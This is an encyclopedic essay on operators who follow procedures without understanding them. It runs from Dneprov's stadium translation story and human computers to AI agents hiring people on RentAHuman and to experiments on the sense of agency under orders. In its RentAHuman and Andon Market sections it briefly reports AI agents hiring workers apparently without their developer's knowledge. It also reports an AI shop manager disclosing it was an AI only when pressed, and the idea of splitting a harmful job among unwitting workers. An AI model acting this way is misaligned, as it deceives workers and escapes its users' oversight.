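# Carrying out automated processes without understanding them: agency, trust, responsibility and the Chinese room

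## Carrying out a procedure without knowing what it does

People often follow steps set by a written procedure, a computer program or an AI system without knowing what the whole process does. Such a person is an *operator*. Psychologists study how much control operators feel they have, and when operators refuse an instruction. Lawyers and moral philosophers disagree about who is responsible for the result when nobody involved understood the whole process. In John Searle's Chinese room (1980), the best-known argument against machine understanding in the philosophy of mind, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules.

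### A stadium that translated Portuguese

*The Game* (Dneprov, 1961), a story by the physicist Anatoly Mickevich under the pen name A. Dneprov, anticipated Searle's argument, with fourteen hundred operators instead of one. At a congress of young Soviet mathematicians, the delegates agree to spend a Sunday on what their host, Professor Zarubin, calls a purely mathematical game. Zarubin seats them in rows in a stadium. Each has a personal binary number and a rule for adding something to any number that arrives, or shortening it, and passing the result to a neighbour. Zarubin explains the rules three times, and everyone agrees that they are clear. His organiser, Klochko, has already warned the delegates that the game will be ruined if anybody gives up.

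The narrator's job is to keep the first four digits of each number he hears and drop the rest. The man on his right says "one-one-one-zero-one-zero", and he says "one-one-one-zero" to the girl in front. By the third hour he has dealt with at least seventy numbers. The people around him lie down and chat, stopping only to do sums that have become automatic. The girl in front, a student from Saratov, is hot, dizzy and bored, and walks out before the end. The narrator has no rule for an empty place, so he passes her numbers to the man on her left.

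The next day Zarubin asks who knows what they did. Some guess that it was a test of attention, others that it was a check on the reliability of binary codes. He asks who speaks Portuguese, and nobody does. Then he reads out a Portuguese sentence and the Russian translation that the delegates in the stadium produced, which in the English version of the story reads: "The greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous ekkedt." The last word should be "effort". Zarubin concludes that somebody left early or otherwise broke the rules. He had used the delegates as the parts of a Ural, a Soviet computer of the time. The Georgian delegation was its memory and held the program, the Ukrainians had the rules of grammar, and the Russian team had the dictionary.

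One delegate protests that nobody can manage a task without understanding it, the belief Zarubin set out to overturn. Zarubin's larger aim is to settle whether machines can think, and most of the audience now shouts that they cannot. Anton Golovin, a cybernetics enthusiast, objects. He says that each participant in the game acted like a switch or a neuron, and that nobody has ever claimed a single neuron has thoughts, because a thought is the joint product of many neurons. Golovin sits down after Zarubin replies that the air over the stadium must then have been full of "machine superthoughts" unknown to the people producing them.

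Zarubin's reply is closer to mockery than to argument. Golovin had said that a whole can have a property that its parts lack, and the parts' ignorance is no evidence against that. But Golovin gives no reason to believe that this particular whole had any thoughts during the few hours it existed. Zarubin's conclusion that thinking is a "higher form of motion of living matter" also goes well beyond what the game could establish. Azarov (2022), in *John Searle's Chinese Room, and Its Predecessor*, traces this conclusion to a view of the brain that Searle did not share. Searle held that the brain is a machine and that it thinks, whereas Dneprov denied that an organism is a machine. Azarov adds that philosophers wrote many criticisms of Searle but did not answer Dneprov's story.

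Zarubin did understand the task. He wrote, encoded and distributed the program, and he could tell at a glance that "ekkedt" was wrong. The stadium therefore shows that people can execute a procedure without understanding it, but not that the procedure could have been created without anyone who understood it.

### Why the steps can do without understanding

The delegates could translate without Portuguese because Zarubin had turned translation into an *effective procedure*. Logicians use this term for a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity, to get a result in a finite number of steps. Each instruction must depend on something the operator can recognise by its form alone, such as whether a digit is 0 or 1. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who did most to make the idea precise, wrote in 1950 that a human calculator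 follows fixed rules and "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail".

A small procedure of this kind needs only a sheet of paper with the letters A, B and C on it. The person carrying it out puts a finger on A, then reads a string of 0s and 1s from left to right, following the table at each digit.

| Finger on | Next digit is 0 | Next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | stay on A | move to B |
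| B | move to C | move to A |
| C | move to B | stay on C |

Dneprov's narrator received the string 111010, which moves the finger from A to B, A, B, C, C and finally B. Anyone who can tell a 0 from a 1 will end on the same letter. That letter gives the remainder when the binary number is divided by three. A stands for remainder 0, B for 1 and C for 2. In decimal, 111010 is 58, which is 3 × 19 + 1.

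The table works because adding a digit *d* to the end of a binary number *n* gives 2*n* + *d*. If *n* leaves the remainder *r* when divided by three, the longer number leaves the same remainder as 2*r* + *d*. With the finger on C, *r* is 2; a 0 gives 4, which leaves 1, so the finger goes to B. A person who grasps this can write the corresponding table for division by five, or notice a misprint. Someone who only moves the finger gets equally correct answers but can do neither. *Understanding* here means grasping what a thing means or why it holds, well enough to explain it and to say what would change if conditions changed.

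When the narrator follows his rule and cuts 111010 down to 1110, he also divides 58 by four and discards the remainder, which leaves 14. A mathematician who thought about it would see this at once, but it would not help him guess that the stadium was translating a sentence. The same step is the removal of two digits, a division by four and a small part of a translation, and an operator can know that he is doing one of these things without knowing that he is doing the others.

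### Human computers and the paper machine

Dneprov's story is fiction, and it gives too few of the rules for anyone to check whether his stadium could have translated anything. But real teams had worked this way since the 1790s, and "computer" was a job title until the middle of the twentieth century.

Gaspard de Prony, who directed the French land survey after the Revolution, had to produce new trigonometric and logarithmic tables for the decimal division of the circle. He could not hope to finish them in his lifetime by the older methods. According to his 1824 address in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, he opened a second-hand copy of Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* at the pages on pin-making and decided to manufacture logarithms as one manufactures pins. Four or five eminent mathematicians chose the formulas, and seven or eight experienced calculators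 turned these into starting numbers. Seventy or eighty others, who needed only to write legibly and to know "the first two rules of arithmetic", did the rest, each performing 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day. Nearly all of them, de Prony said, had no theoretical understanding of the work. Many had taken refuge in the workshop from the politics of the time.

Addition and subtraction were enough because of the method of differences. If a worker receives a sheet with the top line 1, 3, 2, he makes the next line by adding the second number to the first, adding the third to the second, and copying the third, which gives 4, 5, 2. The following lines are 9, 7, 2 and 16, 9, 2. The left-hand column lists the square numbers, although the worker has not multiplied anything. Charles Babbage used the same series to explain the calculating engine he was building to do such work. For logarithms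 and sines, no column stays exactly constant, so small errors build up down the sheet. The calculators therefore had to supply a fresh top line for each sheet, and the workers filled in the other ninety-nine. De Prony estimated that this last stage produced about 99 per cent of some 2.3 million numbers.

De Prony also claimed that the workers of the most limited intelligence produced the sheets with the fewest mistakes, but he gave no counts and was praising his own system some thirty years after the event. Ignorance might make operators more reliable, since a person who knows roughly what the answer should be may be tempted to skip steps. But the accuracy of the tables probably owes more to checking. The workers did every calculation twice, and *Human computers, the labourious history of computing*, an essay by the art collective RYBN, reports that comparing the two versions for errors took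 three years.

In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), Babbage argued that dividing mental work saves money because a manager can buy just the skill that each part requires. The Mathematical Tables Project, which ran in New York from 1938 to 1947 and employed people left jobless by the Depression, divided its calculations into very simple tasks. According to NIST, the US standards institute, it employed some 450 people at its height. Most of them only added, fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two divided. Many did not understand negative numbers. Gertrude Blanch, the mathematician who led the planning, had them write positive numbers in black and negative ones in red, under a sign saying that black and black make black, and red and red make red. According to The New Inquiry's *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project*,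 a black number with a red one went to the subtraction team. These rules are correct arithmetic for signed numbers, but the people who applied them did not need to know that signed numbers exist.

Some human computers understood the mathematics behind their work. Smithsonian Magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026) profiles Sallie Pero, who had won a college prize in mathematics and taken a master's degree in the subject before she became a computer at the telephone company AT&T in 1915. An operator doesn't need such knowledge to carry out an effective procedure, but may still have it. Dneprov seems to have had this in mind when he filled his stadium with mathematicians.

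Turing's *Intelligent machinery* (1948) describes a "paper machine", a program written in plain language that a person carries out by hand. Turing wrote one that played chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that the operator need not know how to play chess, or even that the game is chess, since a string such as "N–QB7" can be a meaningless mark to the person copying it. The last point is the encyclopedia's reading of Turing, but it follows from how the program works. An opponent outside the room would face a player of some competence, even if the person inside did not know that he was playing a game.

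### Opacity and the three things an operator may not know

Processes that people carry out without understanding them are usually called *epistemically opaque*, a term from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know at that time all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given the person's nature. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, which have too many steps, carried out too fast, for any person or group to follow.

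Under this definition, opacity is relative to a person and a time. The game was opaque to the delegates on Sunday but much less so on Monday, after a few minutes of explanation. It was never essentially opaque, because people had carried out every step and could have retraced it. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* makes a similar point about de Prony's workshop, where the process was opaque to each worker but in principle clear to the mathematician at the top.

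The definition is also strict, because a process is opaque to anyone who doesn't know every relevant element of it. For Humphreys, what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process and partly on the person. On a strict reading, the process was opaque even to Zarubin. He knew all the rules, but he didn't know which step had failed on Sunday, and he had to infer from a misspelt word that something had gone wrong. Nearly every sizeable process is opaque to nearly everyone in this sense, so it helps to ask exactly what a given operator doesn't know.

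Someone carrying out a procedure may not know its *purpose*, meaning what the whole procedure is supposed to achieve. The delegates did not know that they were translating. Zarubin could have told them in one sentence, and whoever took down the final words could then have seen that "ekkedt" was not a word.

An operator can know the purpose of a procedure without knowing the *reason for a step*. If Zarubin had announced the translation in advance, the narrator would still not have known why he should keep four digits and not five. Blanch's staff could know that they were making mathematical tables and still not know why a red number and a black one had to go to another team. This gap takes longer to close because it requires teaching. It also limits what an operator can do when the instructions don't cover a situation, as the narrator found when the girl's place became empty and he had to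 guess.

The *consequence of the output* is what happens when somebody uses the result, or when the result is wrong. An operator can know the purpose of a table and the reason for every line in it without knowing who wants it. During the Second World War the Mathematical Tables Project also met demand from military, nuclear and aeronautical work, as RYBN notes, and a human computer could not tell from a column of black and red figures which of these her work was for. A person who wanted to object to such a use would need this knowledge more than the other two kinds. The designer of a procedure may lack it too, since other people can use the output in ways the designer never planned. The same gaps in knowledge now occur in work that software assigns to people.

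Dneprov's story raises all of these issues and leaves the hardest questions open. The delegates chose to take part, did their sums and passed on the results, but none of them intended to translate anything, so it is unclear whether they translated the sentence or Zarubin did, using them. It is also unclear who should answer for the wrong word in the translation. The student from Saratov left despite Klochko's warning, the narrator improvised, and Zarubin had told neither of them what a missing person would spoil. Apart from that word, a correct Russian sentence came out of the stadium, though nobody who handled the numbers knew Portuguese. Either Zarubin alone understood the sentence, or the whole arrangement of people and rules did, as Golovin's objection implies, or the game produced a translation without any understanding.

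## How software and AI agents direct people's work

De Prony needed about a dozen skilled people to divide up the work and keep the others supplied with sheets. Software now does much of this supervising. *Algorithmic management* is the use of software to assign, time, monitor and evaluate people's work, and its best-known users are warehouses and delivery services. Online piecework sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk hand out small paid tasks, such as labelling a picture. Since February 2026, people have also been able to take jobs from AI agents, programs that choose and carry out a series of actions to pursue a goal.

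### From a goal to a payment

In all three arrangements, someone divides a goal into tasks, and each task goes to a person along with instructions. Payment or a penalty then depends on a check of the result. The operator can see different information at each step.

When a customer orders a kettle and two books from an online shop, the shop's software may combine the order with thirty others and plan one walk through the warehouse to collect everything. The worker's handheld scanner shows her a shelf number and an item. She knows the purpose of her work, but not why one shelf comes before another or what her colleagues are collecting. People who do piecework online may not know its purpose either. A person who draws boxes around the pedestrians in a street photograph may not know which company wants the boxes, or for what product. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri call the human labour behind apparently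 automated systems "ghost work", as YeckehZaare (2026) notes in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*.

The next step is to match tasks to people. A delivery app may show a courier a fee and two addresses and give her a few seconds to accept. It doesn't have to show her who else received the offer or why she did. On piecework sites, people can choose tasks from a list, which gives them more discretion. But nobody pays them for the time they spend searching, waiting and working out which clients are reliable.

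Operators see their instructions better than any other part of the cycle, but even very exact instructions may not include a reason. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a listing on RentAHuman, the marketplace for AI agents, that asked for someone to walk slowly in circles in front of Porto City Hall for ten minutes and record a video. The listing did not explain what the walk was for, and somebody did it for €9. A missing reason matters little until something goes wrong. A courier who finds a door locked, for example, can't choose sensibly between leaving the parcel with a neighbour and coming back tomorrow unless she knows whether it contains shoes or insulin.

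Workers often find it harder to see how their results are evaluated. A warehouse worker may know her hourly target but not how the software counts five minutes spent waiting at a blocked aisle. On a piecework site, the client may give several people the same task and compare their answers. Someone who disagrees with the rest may be right and still lose the fee, without ever seeing the other answers. Penalties can also be hard to recognise. If an app responds to a low rating by sending fewer offers, the courier may think that demand is low that week.

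Workers appear to dislike this uncertainty. In the research that YeckehZaare reviews, people who work through such apps report being unsure what data the platforms collect, and those whom algorithms monitor more closely report less trust and more concern about privacy. The monitoring may not be the only cause, since companies that watch their workers closely may also treat them worse in other ways.

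### RentAHuman

Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman in early February 2026. People who want work create a profile with their location, skills and hourly rate. Soon after the launch, rates ranged from about $25 to nearly $70, according to Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* (2026).

An agent connects to RentAHuman through a programming interface or through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving language models access to outside tools. It can then search the profiles and message a suitable person. Heise online's *Rent a human* explains that it can also publish a "bounty", a public listing with a price, to which people apply. RentAHuman invites customers to let their agent choose the worker. Whoever posts the task sets the place and the proof required, such as a photograph, and the site holds the money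 until the poster approves the proof. At launch, it paid in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies meant to keep a steady value. In *RentAHuman*, a company profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, Liteplo describes the idea as "turning humans into API's endpoints". In other words, a program can request an errand from a person much as it would request a forecast from a weather service.

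Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found an automated system that had posted seven listings asking people to phone a particular organisation and send the answers, in a fixed format, to a web address where software collected them. Callers could learn from the listing what to ask, but not what the answers were for. In another case, an account called "Cursor Agent" posted programming and design tasks, apparently from inside a code editor. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that the software developer using the editor may not have known about the tasks. If so, the worker did not know the client, who was unaware of having hired anyone.

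According to heise online, some of the tasks on the site were nonsense, probably meant to feed the hype around AI agents. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes an offer of $100 to hold up a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign", and one of $5 for photographs of things that an AI would find "fascinating or confusing". Other tasks were ordinary errands, such as collecting a registered package from a post office. Just under half of the 779 task listings that YeckehZaare collected on 31 May required someone to do something in the physical world, and people could do the rest at a screen.

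These listings often ask workers to reveal a lot about themselves. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37 per cent asked for a photograph as proof, 31 per cent for proof of identity, and 19 per cent for work, availability or evidence on more than one occasion. Some of these demands may be part of the task rather than an extra burden, but a worker may still have to identify herself to a client she knows only by a display name.

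By 20 February the site was reporting 539,000 registered workers. On that day Mehta and Deshkumar found 303 public listings, with places for 12,049 people because some tasks needed hundreds. Even if a different person had filled every place, only about one registered worker in 45 would have had a job. The site marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those recorded no filled places, so the mark does not show that anyone did the work. By the end of May, clients had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings in YeckehZaare's sample, though a cancellation does not necessarily mean the job went wrong.

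Two people who tried RentAHuman in its first weeks earned nothing. One was the reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). The other, either Mehta or Deshkumar, followed an Instagram page as a listing asked and sent a screenshot, but the client never accepted the application. These two cases don't show how often this happens, and no public figures show how many jobs RentAHuman has paid for. The site has since advertised more than 787,000 profiles, but that number measures interest in the site rather than employment.

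**Who sets the tasks.** Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings in February, or 33 per cent, had come through the programming interface or the Model Context Protocol. In May, 72 of the 779 listings in YeckehZaare's study, or 9 per cent, carried a label naming an agent or bot as the client. The two studies measured different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that agents' use had fallen. The first figure counts listings that arrived through a channel for programs, but a person may have decided on the task and written the program. The second relies on labels that users or the platform supply. In February, all 99 listings that came through those channels carried the label "human".

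Neither figure therefore gives the share of tasks that an agent thought of by itself. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from "humans who run or use agents". A worker has no reliable way to tell whether a person or an agent thought of a task. In October, someone was paid $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job". The money came from Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try out the platform.

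### A shop with an AI manager

Most RentAHuman listings are for short, separate jobs. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents in real businesses, put an agent in charge of regular staff. In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a shop selling books, candles and games, run by Luna, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude models. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a three-year lease and told it to make a profit, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026). Luna chose the products, prices and opening hours, and hired two or three people (accounts differ). Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna told applicants it was an AI only if they pressed it, for example by asking it to turn on its camera during a call.

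Staff at Andon Labs still approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise, so Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, exaggerates when he describes the company's businesses as having no human decision-makers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs is also the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

People also played a large part in Luna's best-known decision. In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Months earlier, Luna had written a staff handbook that allowed a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in thirty days, but it then excused the employee every time. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook, and Luna then proposed a verbal warning. When Andon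 Labs told it that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place, Luna recommended dismissal. Human staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Inconsistent enforcement is therefore a problem as well as hidden rules. This rule was in writing, but an employee who had read it could not have predicted what Luna would do, because Luna did not apply it for months. Luna could be strict at other times. When the employee left the shop unattended during a shift, Luna messaged them to come straight back, noting that the front-door camera showed an empty store.

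In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*, one employee said this was the easiest job he had ever had, because his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers called the experience "nauseating and disgusting". There were so few staff that these individual opinions are weak evidence about AI managers in general.

Most of the details come from Andon Labs, which benefits from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing. But the company has published facts that make its agent look worse, including the forgotten handbook, and these are easier to believe. After five months, the shop had not made a profit and its balance had fallen to $61,186.

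### What bureaucracies already hide

Organisations run entirely by people also keep workers from seeing the whole process. The sociologist Max Weber described bureaucracy as administration through fixed rules, separate offices and written files. A clerk in a bureaucracy may check signatures on a form without knowing what the form is for, and a factory worker may not know who buys the bolts they make. Human managers often don't explain why they promoted or dismissed someone. It would be nearly impossible to divide work if everyone had to understand all of it, so workers' ignorance is not in itself an objection to software directing them.

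Software lets one supervisor direct and watch workers far more closely. A foreman can check on each worker a few times a day, while a scanner can record every item. The busiest agent account in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample posted twenty listings, with a median gap of 28 seconds between them. A person who had to write each of those instructions would have more time to notice an odd one.

Workers can also find it harder to get an explanation. Gertrude Blanch could have told her staff why a red number and a black one went to the subtraction team. A program that only schedules deliveries cannot answer such a question. An AI agent can, possibly faster than a busy manager would, but its answer may be wrong or incomplete. Luna replied to an employee's message about being late without taking its own attendance policy into account. An agent that receives its task from another program may have no information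 about the client's purpose, so it could not explain it to a worker who asked.

Workers who take single tasks may also have no colleagues to ask. The delegates in Dneprov's stadium sat side by side and could compare their guesses the next day. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that a client on RentAHuman could split a project between two people who never learn of each other. Each might do something harmless without seeing that the combination is harmful. This makes it harder for workers to know when to refuse, and harder to settle who is liable afterwards. Employment agencies and subcontractors can separate workers in the same way, but an AI agent can do it even for a ten-dollar errand.

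### The case for and against such work

Some people have good reasons to prefer this kind of work. They can fit a task around childcare or another job, see the fee beforehand, and ignore a listing they dislike without facing a manager. Entry is easy, as RentAHuman accepts profiles from more than a hundred countries, and 92 per cent of the listings in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample allowed remote work. Software can also supervise more fairly than a bad-tempered foreman, since it can apply the same rule to everyone and keep a record for disputes.

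These benefits depend on conditions that existing arrangements often fail to meet. The freedom to turn down work does little for someone who needs the next fee or whose rating falls with each refusal. Easy entry doesn't help much when there are 45 registered workers for every place. Supervision is consistent only if the software follows its rules, and a worker who wants to challenge a decision needs to see the record. The operator may also feel less in control of her work, even when she chose the task freely.

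The strongest complaint is that workers lack information that clients and platforms could easily provide. A listing could state the task's purpose, how the client will judge the work and whom to ask about it. Mehta and Deshkumar propose that platforms should have to disclose whether a client is an AI agent, and should stop clients from closing a task that people have applied for without paying or formally rejecting those applicants. YeckehZaare's list of thirteen possible requirements, from a photograph to repeated checks, could help people compare what jobs involve, although no workers have tested it yet. Disclosures would also need some verification, because workers learn almost nothing from a label that reads "human" on nearly every listing.

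## What following instructions does to the sense of agency

In psychology, the *sense of agency* is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. This feeling can differ from the control a person has. A courier who follows an app's route controls her van but not the order of her stops, and she may or may not feel in control of either. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, 2021) mentions someone trying to ride an unfamiliar bicycle, who knows that she is making it move but feels little control over it. Conversely, a pedestrian who presses a disconnected button at a crossing may believe that she stopped the traffic.

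A weaker sense of agency could make operators less careful. Caspar and colleagues suggest that a worker whose manager orders him to neglect safety rules may take bigger risks if he feels less agency over what follows. Feeling less responsible doesn't reduce his actual responsibility.

### Milgram's agentic state

In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, recruited volunteers for what he said was a study of learning. An experimenter instructed them to give another man an electric shock for each mistake he made, and to raise the voltage each time. Unknown to the volunteers, the man was an accomplice and received no shocks. In the best-known version, 65 per cent of them went on to the highest voltage.

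Milgram explained obedience by proposing that a person under orders can enter an *agentic state*, in which he sees himself as the instrument of somebody else's wishes. He still wants to do the job properly and feels responsible to the authority for doing so, but he doesn't feel responsible for its effect on the victim. The name is confusing because "agentic" here means acting as another person's agent, while someone in this state has a weak sense of agency in the modern meaning of the term.

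Volunteers' own accounts are poor evidence that orders weaken the sense of agency. People who have just harmed somebody may say that they felt little control in order to escape blame, as Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024) point out in *Obedience induces agentic shifts*. Milgram also thought that the change in feeling helped to produce the obedience. Giving people orders and then measuring their sense of agency can show that orders weaken it, but not that weakening it makes people obey.

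### Judging the time between a keypress and a tone

To avoid relying on self-reports, researchers ask people to estimate the time between a key press and the tone that follows it. People tend to judge this gap as shorter when they press the key voluntarily than when something else causes the movement, such as a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls it. Psychologists call this effect *intentional binding*, and many treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Participants have no obvious way to use the estimate to make themselves look better.

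Suppose a tone sounds 500 milliseconds after a keypress. A participant estimates the gap at 430 milliseconds when she chooses the key herself, and at 480 when somebody tells her which key to press. Subtracting each estimate from the true gap gives a binding score of 70 milliseconds for the free choice and 20 for the order, so the order reduces binding by 50 milliseconds. Real experiments vary the gap, typically among 200, 500 and 800 milliseconds, and average the estimates over dozens of trials.

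The comparison has to be between two conditions for the same person, because some people prefer large numbers and others small ones. Nobody knows how strong a sense of agency corresponds to 50 milliseconds, or whether the loss of agency doubles when the difference does.

### Where the agency goes when one person commands another

In 2016 Emilie Caspar and three colleagues combined this measure with a milder version of Milgram's set-up. Volunteers worked in pairs and took turns as "agent" and "victim". In one version, with 42 participants, the agent could earn money by taking it from the victim, and in another by giving the victim a real, painful electric shock. Agents first made their own choices, and then the experimenter stood beside them and told them what to do on each trial. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) gives the average estimates in the shock version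 as 367 milliseconds for free choices and 426 under orders. The agents also said they felt less responsible when they were obeying.

If the person who obeys loses some sense of agency, the person in command might gain it. Caspar and colleagues tested this in 2018 with 36 women, and analysed the results of 35. The women worked in groups of three and took turns as commander, agent and victim. In one condition, the agent decided whether to give a shock and earned five cents for each one she gave, while the commander only watched. In the other, the commander decided and gave a spoken order, and both earned the money. Commander and agent each estimated the time between the agent's keypress and the tone.

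The agents' average estimate rose from 437 milliseconds when they chose to 487 when they obeyed. The commanders' estimates hardly changed, at 475 milliseconds when they watched and 477 when they gave the orders. If the agency the agents lost had passed to the commanders, the commanders' estimates should have been clearly lower when they gave the orders, so on this measure it did not pass to them.

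The commanders themselves, however, rated their responsibility at about 82 per cent when they gave orders. Agents who chose freely gave a similar rating of 89 per cent, while agents under orders rated theirs at 41 per cent. Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders say they feel responsible because they know they should. But the commanders only gave spoken orders, and binding may depend on moving one's own hand.

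A second experiment, with 31 women in the analysis, dealt with part of this problem. The commander now pressed a key to display her order on the agent's screen, then estimated the time from her keypress to the tone. Agents again gave longer estimates when they had to obey (413 milliseconds) than when they were free to ignore the order (372). The commanders' estimates did not differ reliably between the two conditions. Since the commanders' interval included the agent's reaction time, their figures cannot be compared with the agents'. The result therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that power over another person's action did not increase binding. Commanders may still have felt some agency in both conditions.

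Many people in organisations pass on decisions that they neither make nor carry out. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) compared 48 people as intermediaries and as commanders. As intermediaries, participants relayed the experimenter's order to a human agent. As commanders, they decided for themselves and gave the order to either a human or a simple robot.

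Binding did not differ between the three situations, but participants rated their responsibility at 86 per cent when they commanded the robot, 76 per cent when they commanded a person and 56 per cent when they passed on an order. The first two figures may differ because people can share blame more easily with a human subordinate than with a machine. Nobody in this experiment gave the shocks directly, so the similar binding could mean that the sense of agency was equally weak in all three situations or equally strong. In a companion study, Caspar and colleagues scanned the brains of people watching the victim's hand twitch. Areas linked to empathy responded less in commanders and intermediaries than in the direct agents of an earlier experiment.

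Most of these participants had been, or knew they would be, victims too, so some may have been retaliating or copying what the other person had done to them. Akyüz and colleagues ruled this out by testing people who were only ever agents. Participants joined an online meeting, where they could take small sums of money from someone who was secretly working with the researchers. On some trials they chose whether to take the money, and on others a recorded voice told them whether to take it. Among the 42 people in the analysis, the average estimate was 348 milliseconds for free choices and 370 for forced ones, and it made no difference which came first. The effect therefore occurs even when the agents have never been victims and no experimenter is in the room, but it is less than half the size of the one in the 2016 shock experiment.

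The online study also differs from Milgram's in that participants could not disobey on forced trials, because only the key named by the voice worked. They experienced a loss of choice rather than a conflict with authority. A delivery app that greys out every option but one is more like this study than Milgram's.

Choosing to take part in something does not seem to protect a person's sense of agency over the steps that follow. Everyone in these experiments had volunteered, and orders still changed their estimates. This bears on the argument that workers keep their freedom because they can turn down any task.

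### Automation and computer partners

Software can take over an operator's decisions without giving her orders. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, studied this using a flight simulator and thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA who had no expertise in controlling aircraft. Participants watched their aircraft follow a route until another one blocked the way. The participant or the software then had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. A message showed whether the conflict was over.

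At the lowest level of automation, participants chose the heading, set it and engaged it. At the second level, the computer chose the heading, and participants set and engaged it. At the third, the computer also set the heading, and participants only pressed the button to engage it. At the highest level, they only watched. Participants estimated the time between the engagement of the command and the message, and after each block of nine trials they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each added level of automation, the estimates grew longer and the ratings fell.

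Moving from the first level to the second takes away the decision, and moving to the third takes away only manual work. Both changes reduced the sense of agency on both measures. People may therefore feel more in control when they have more to do, even if the computer has already decided everything. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2022 review, describes a related experiment in which people felt the most agency when they had the most options and the least when they had only one.

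The sample of thirteen people was very small. Their estimates changed with automation when the true delay was 1.5 seconds or more, but not when it was 0.75 seconds. At the highest level of automation there was no keypress, so participants estimated the delay from a light and a sound instead. Berberian and colleagues report a strong correlation between the two measures within each person, averaging −0.84. But each correlation is based on four points, and any two quantities that change steadily over four levels will correlate strongly.

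A more recent experiment found that the two measures can give different results. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, had 46 students hold motorised arms that moved a cursor on a screen. The students used the cursor to press one of two virtual buttons, which set off a tone. Sometimes a student controlled the cursor alone, sometimes she shared it with another student, and sometimes she shared it with a computer that picked a button at random and pulled her hand towards it.

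On a scale from −3 to +3, the students rated their agency at 2.6 on average when they acted alone, 0.2 with a human partner and −2.2 with the computer, when a machine dragged them to a button. Their estimates of the time interval, which were reliable enough to analyse for 41 of them, did not follow this pattern. Averaged over the three delays, they were about 495 milliseconds alone, 518 with a person and 488 with the computer, and the differences were not statistically significant.

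Binding was still somewhat related to what the students reported, since those who reported more agency showed stronger binding. Within the human pairs, one student usually came to lead the movement, and leaders showed stronger binding than followers. Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how well someone can predict the result of a movement. A follower has to wait for her partner's next move, whereas the computer pulled steadily towards one button and never switched.

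Unlike an autopilot or a motorised arm, an AI system that gives instructions can explain itself, insist, or write in the first person, as Andon Labs' shop manager Luna does. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) concludes from earlier research that people feel less agency when they attribute more of it to an AI system, even if their actual control stays the same. If so, a chatty AI manager could weaken a worker's sense of agency more than a scanner that gives identical instructions. The paper is philosophical and reports no experiment of its own, so this remains a conjecture about managers like Luna.

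It is also uncertain how much the sense of agency matters in practice. Operators sometimes fail to take over when an automated system breaks down, as in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, and *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* notes that researchers have proposed a lost sense of agency as one cause. A study of self-driving cars in *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* (MIT Sloan Management Review) gives some reason to doubt this. People who trusted the car more were less likely to stay alert enough to take over, but sense of agency had no significant influence on whether people intended to retake control if something went wrong. Intentions, however, are weak evidence of what drivers do in an emergency.

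### Does binding measure agency?

Much of this evidence depends on binding, and psychologists dispute what binding measures. It can occur without any action. In one experiment that Woolford and Suzuki describe, people sat still and watched a virtual copy of their own arm press a key, yet they judged the interval as shorter. People may judge any two events as closer in time when they believe one caused the other. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* interprets the flight-simulator results partly in this way, since automation may have made the button seem less like the cause of the outcome.

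People usually report more control as they get better at a task, so if intentional binding measures felt control, it should get stronger with practice. In *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2025) asked people to learn by trial and error when to press a key to harvest a virtual crop. In three of the four experiments, binding weakened as participants settled on a waiting time, but only when the feedback was lenient and the tone carried no information about their performance. Binding did not weaken when the tone arrived together with the feedback.

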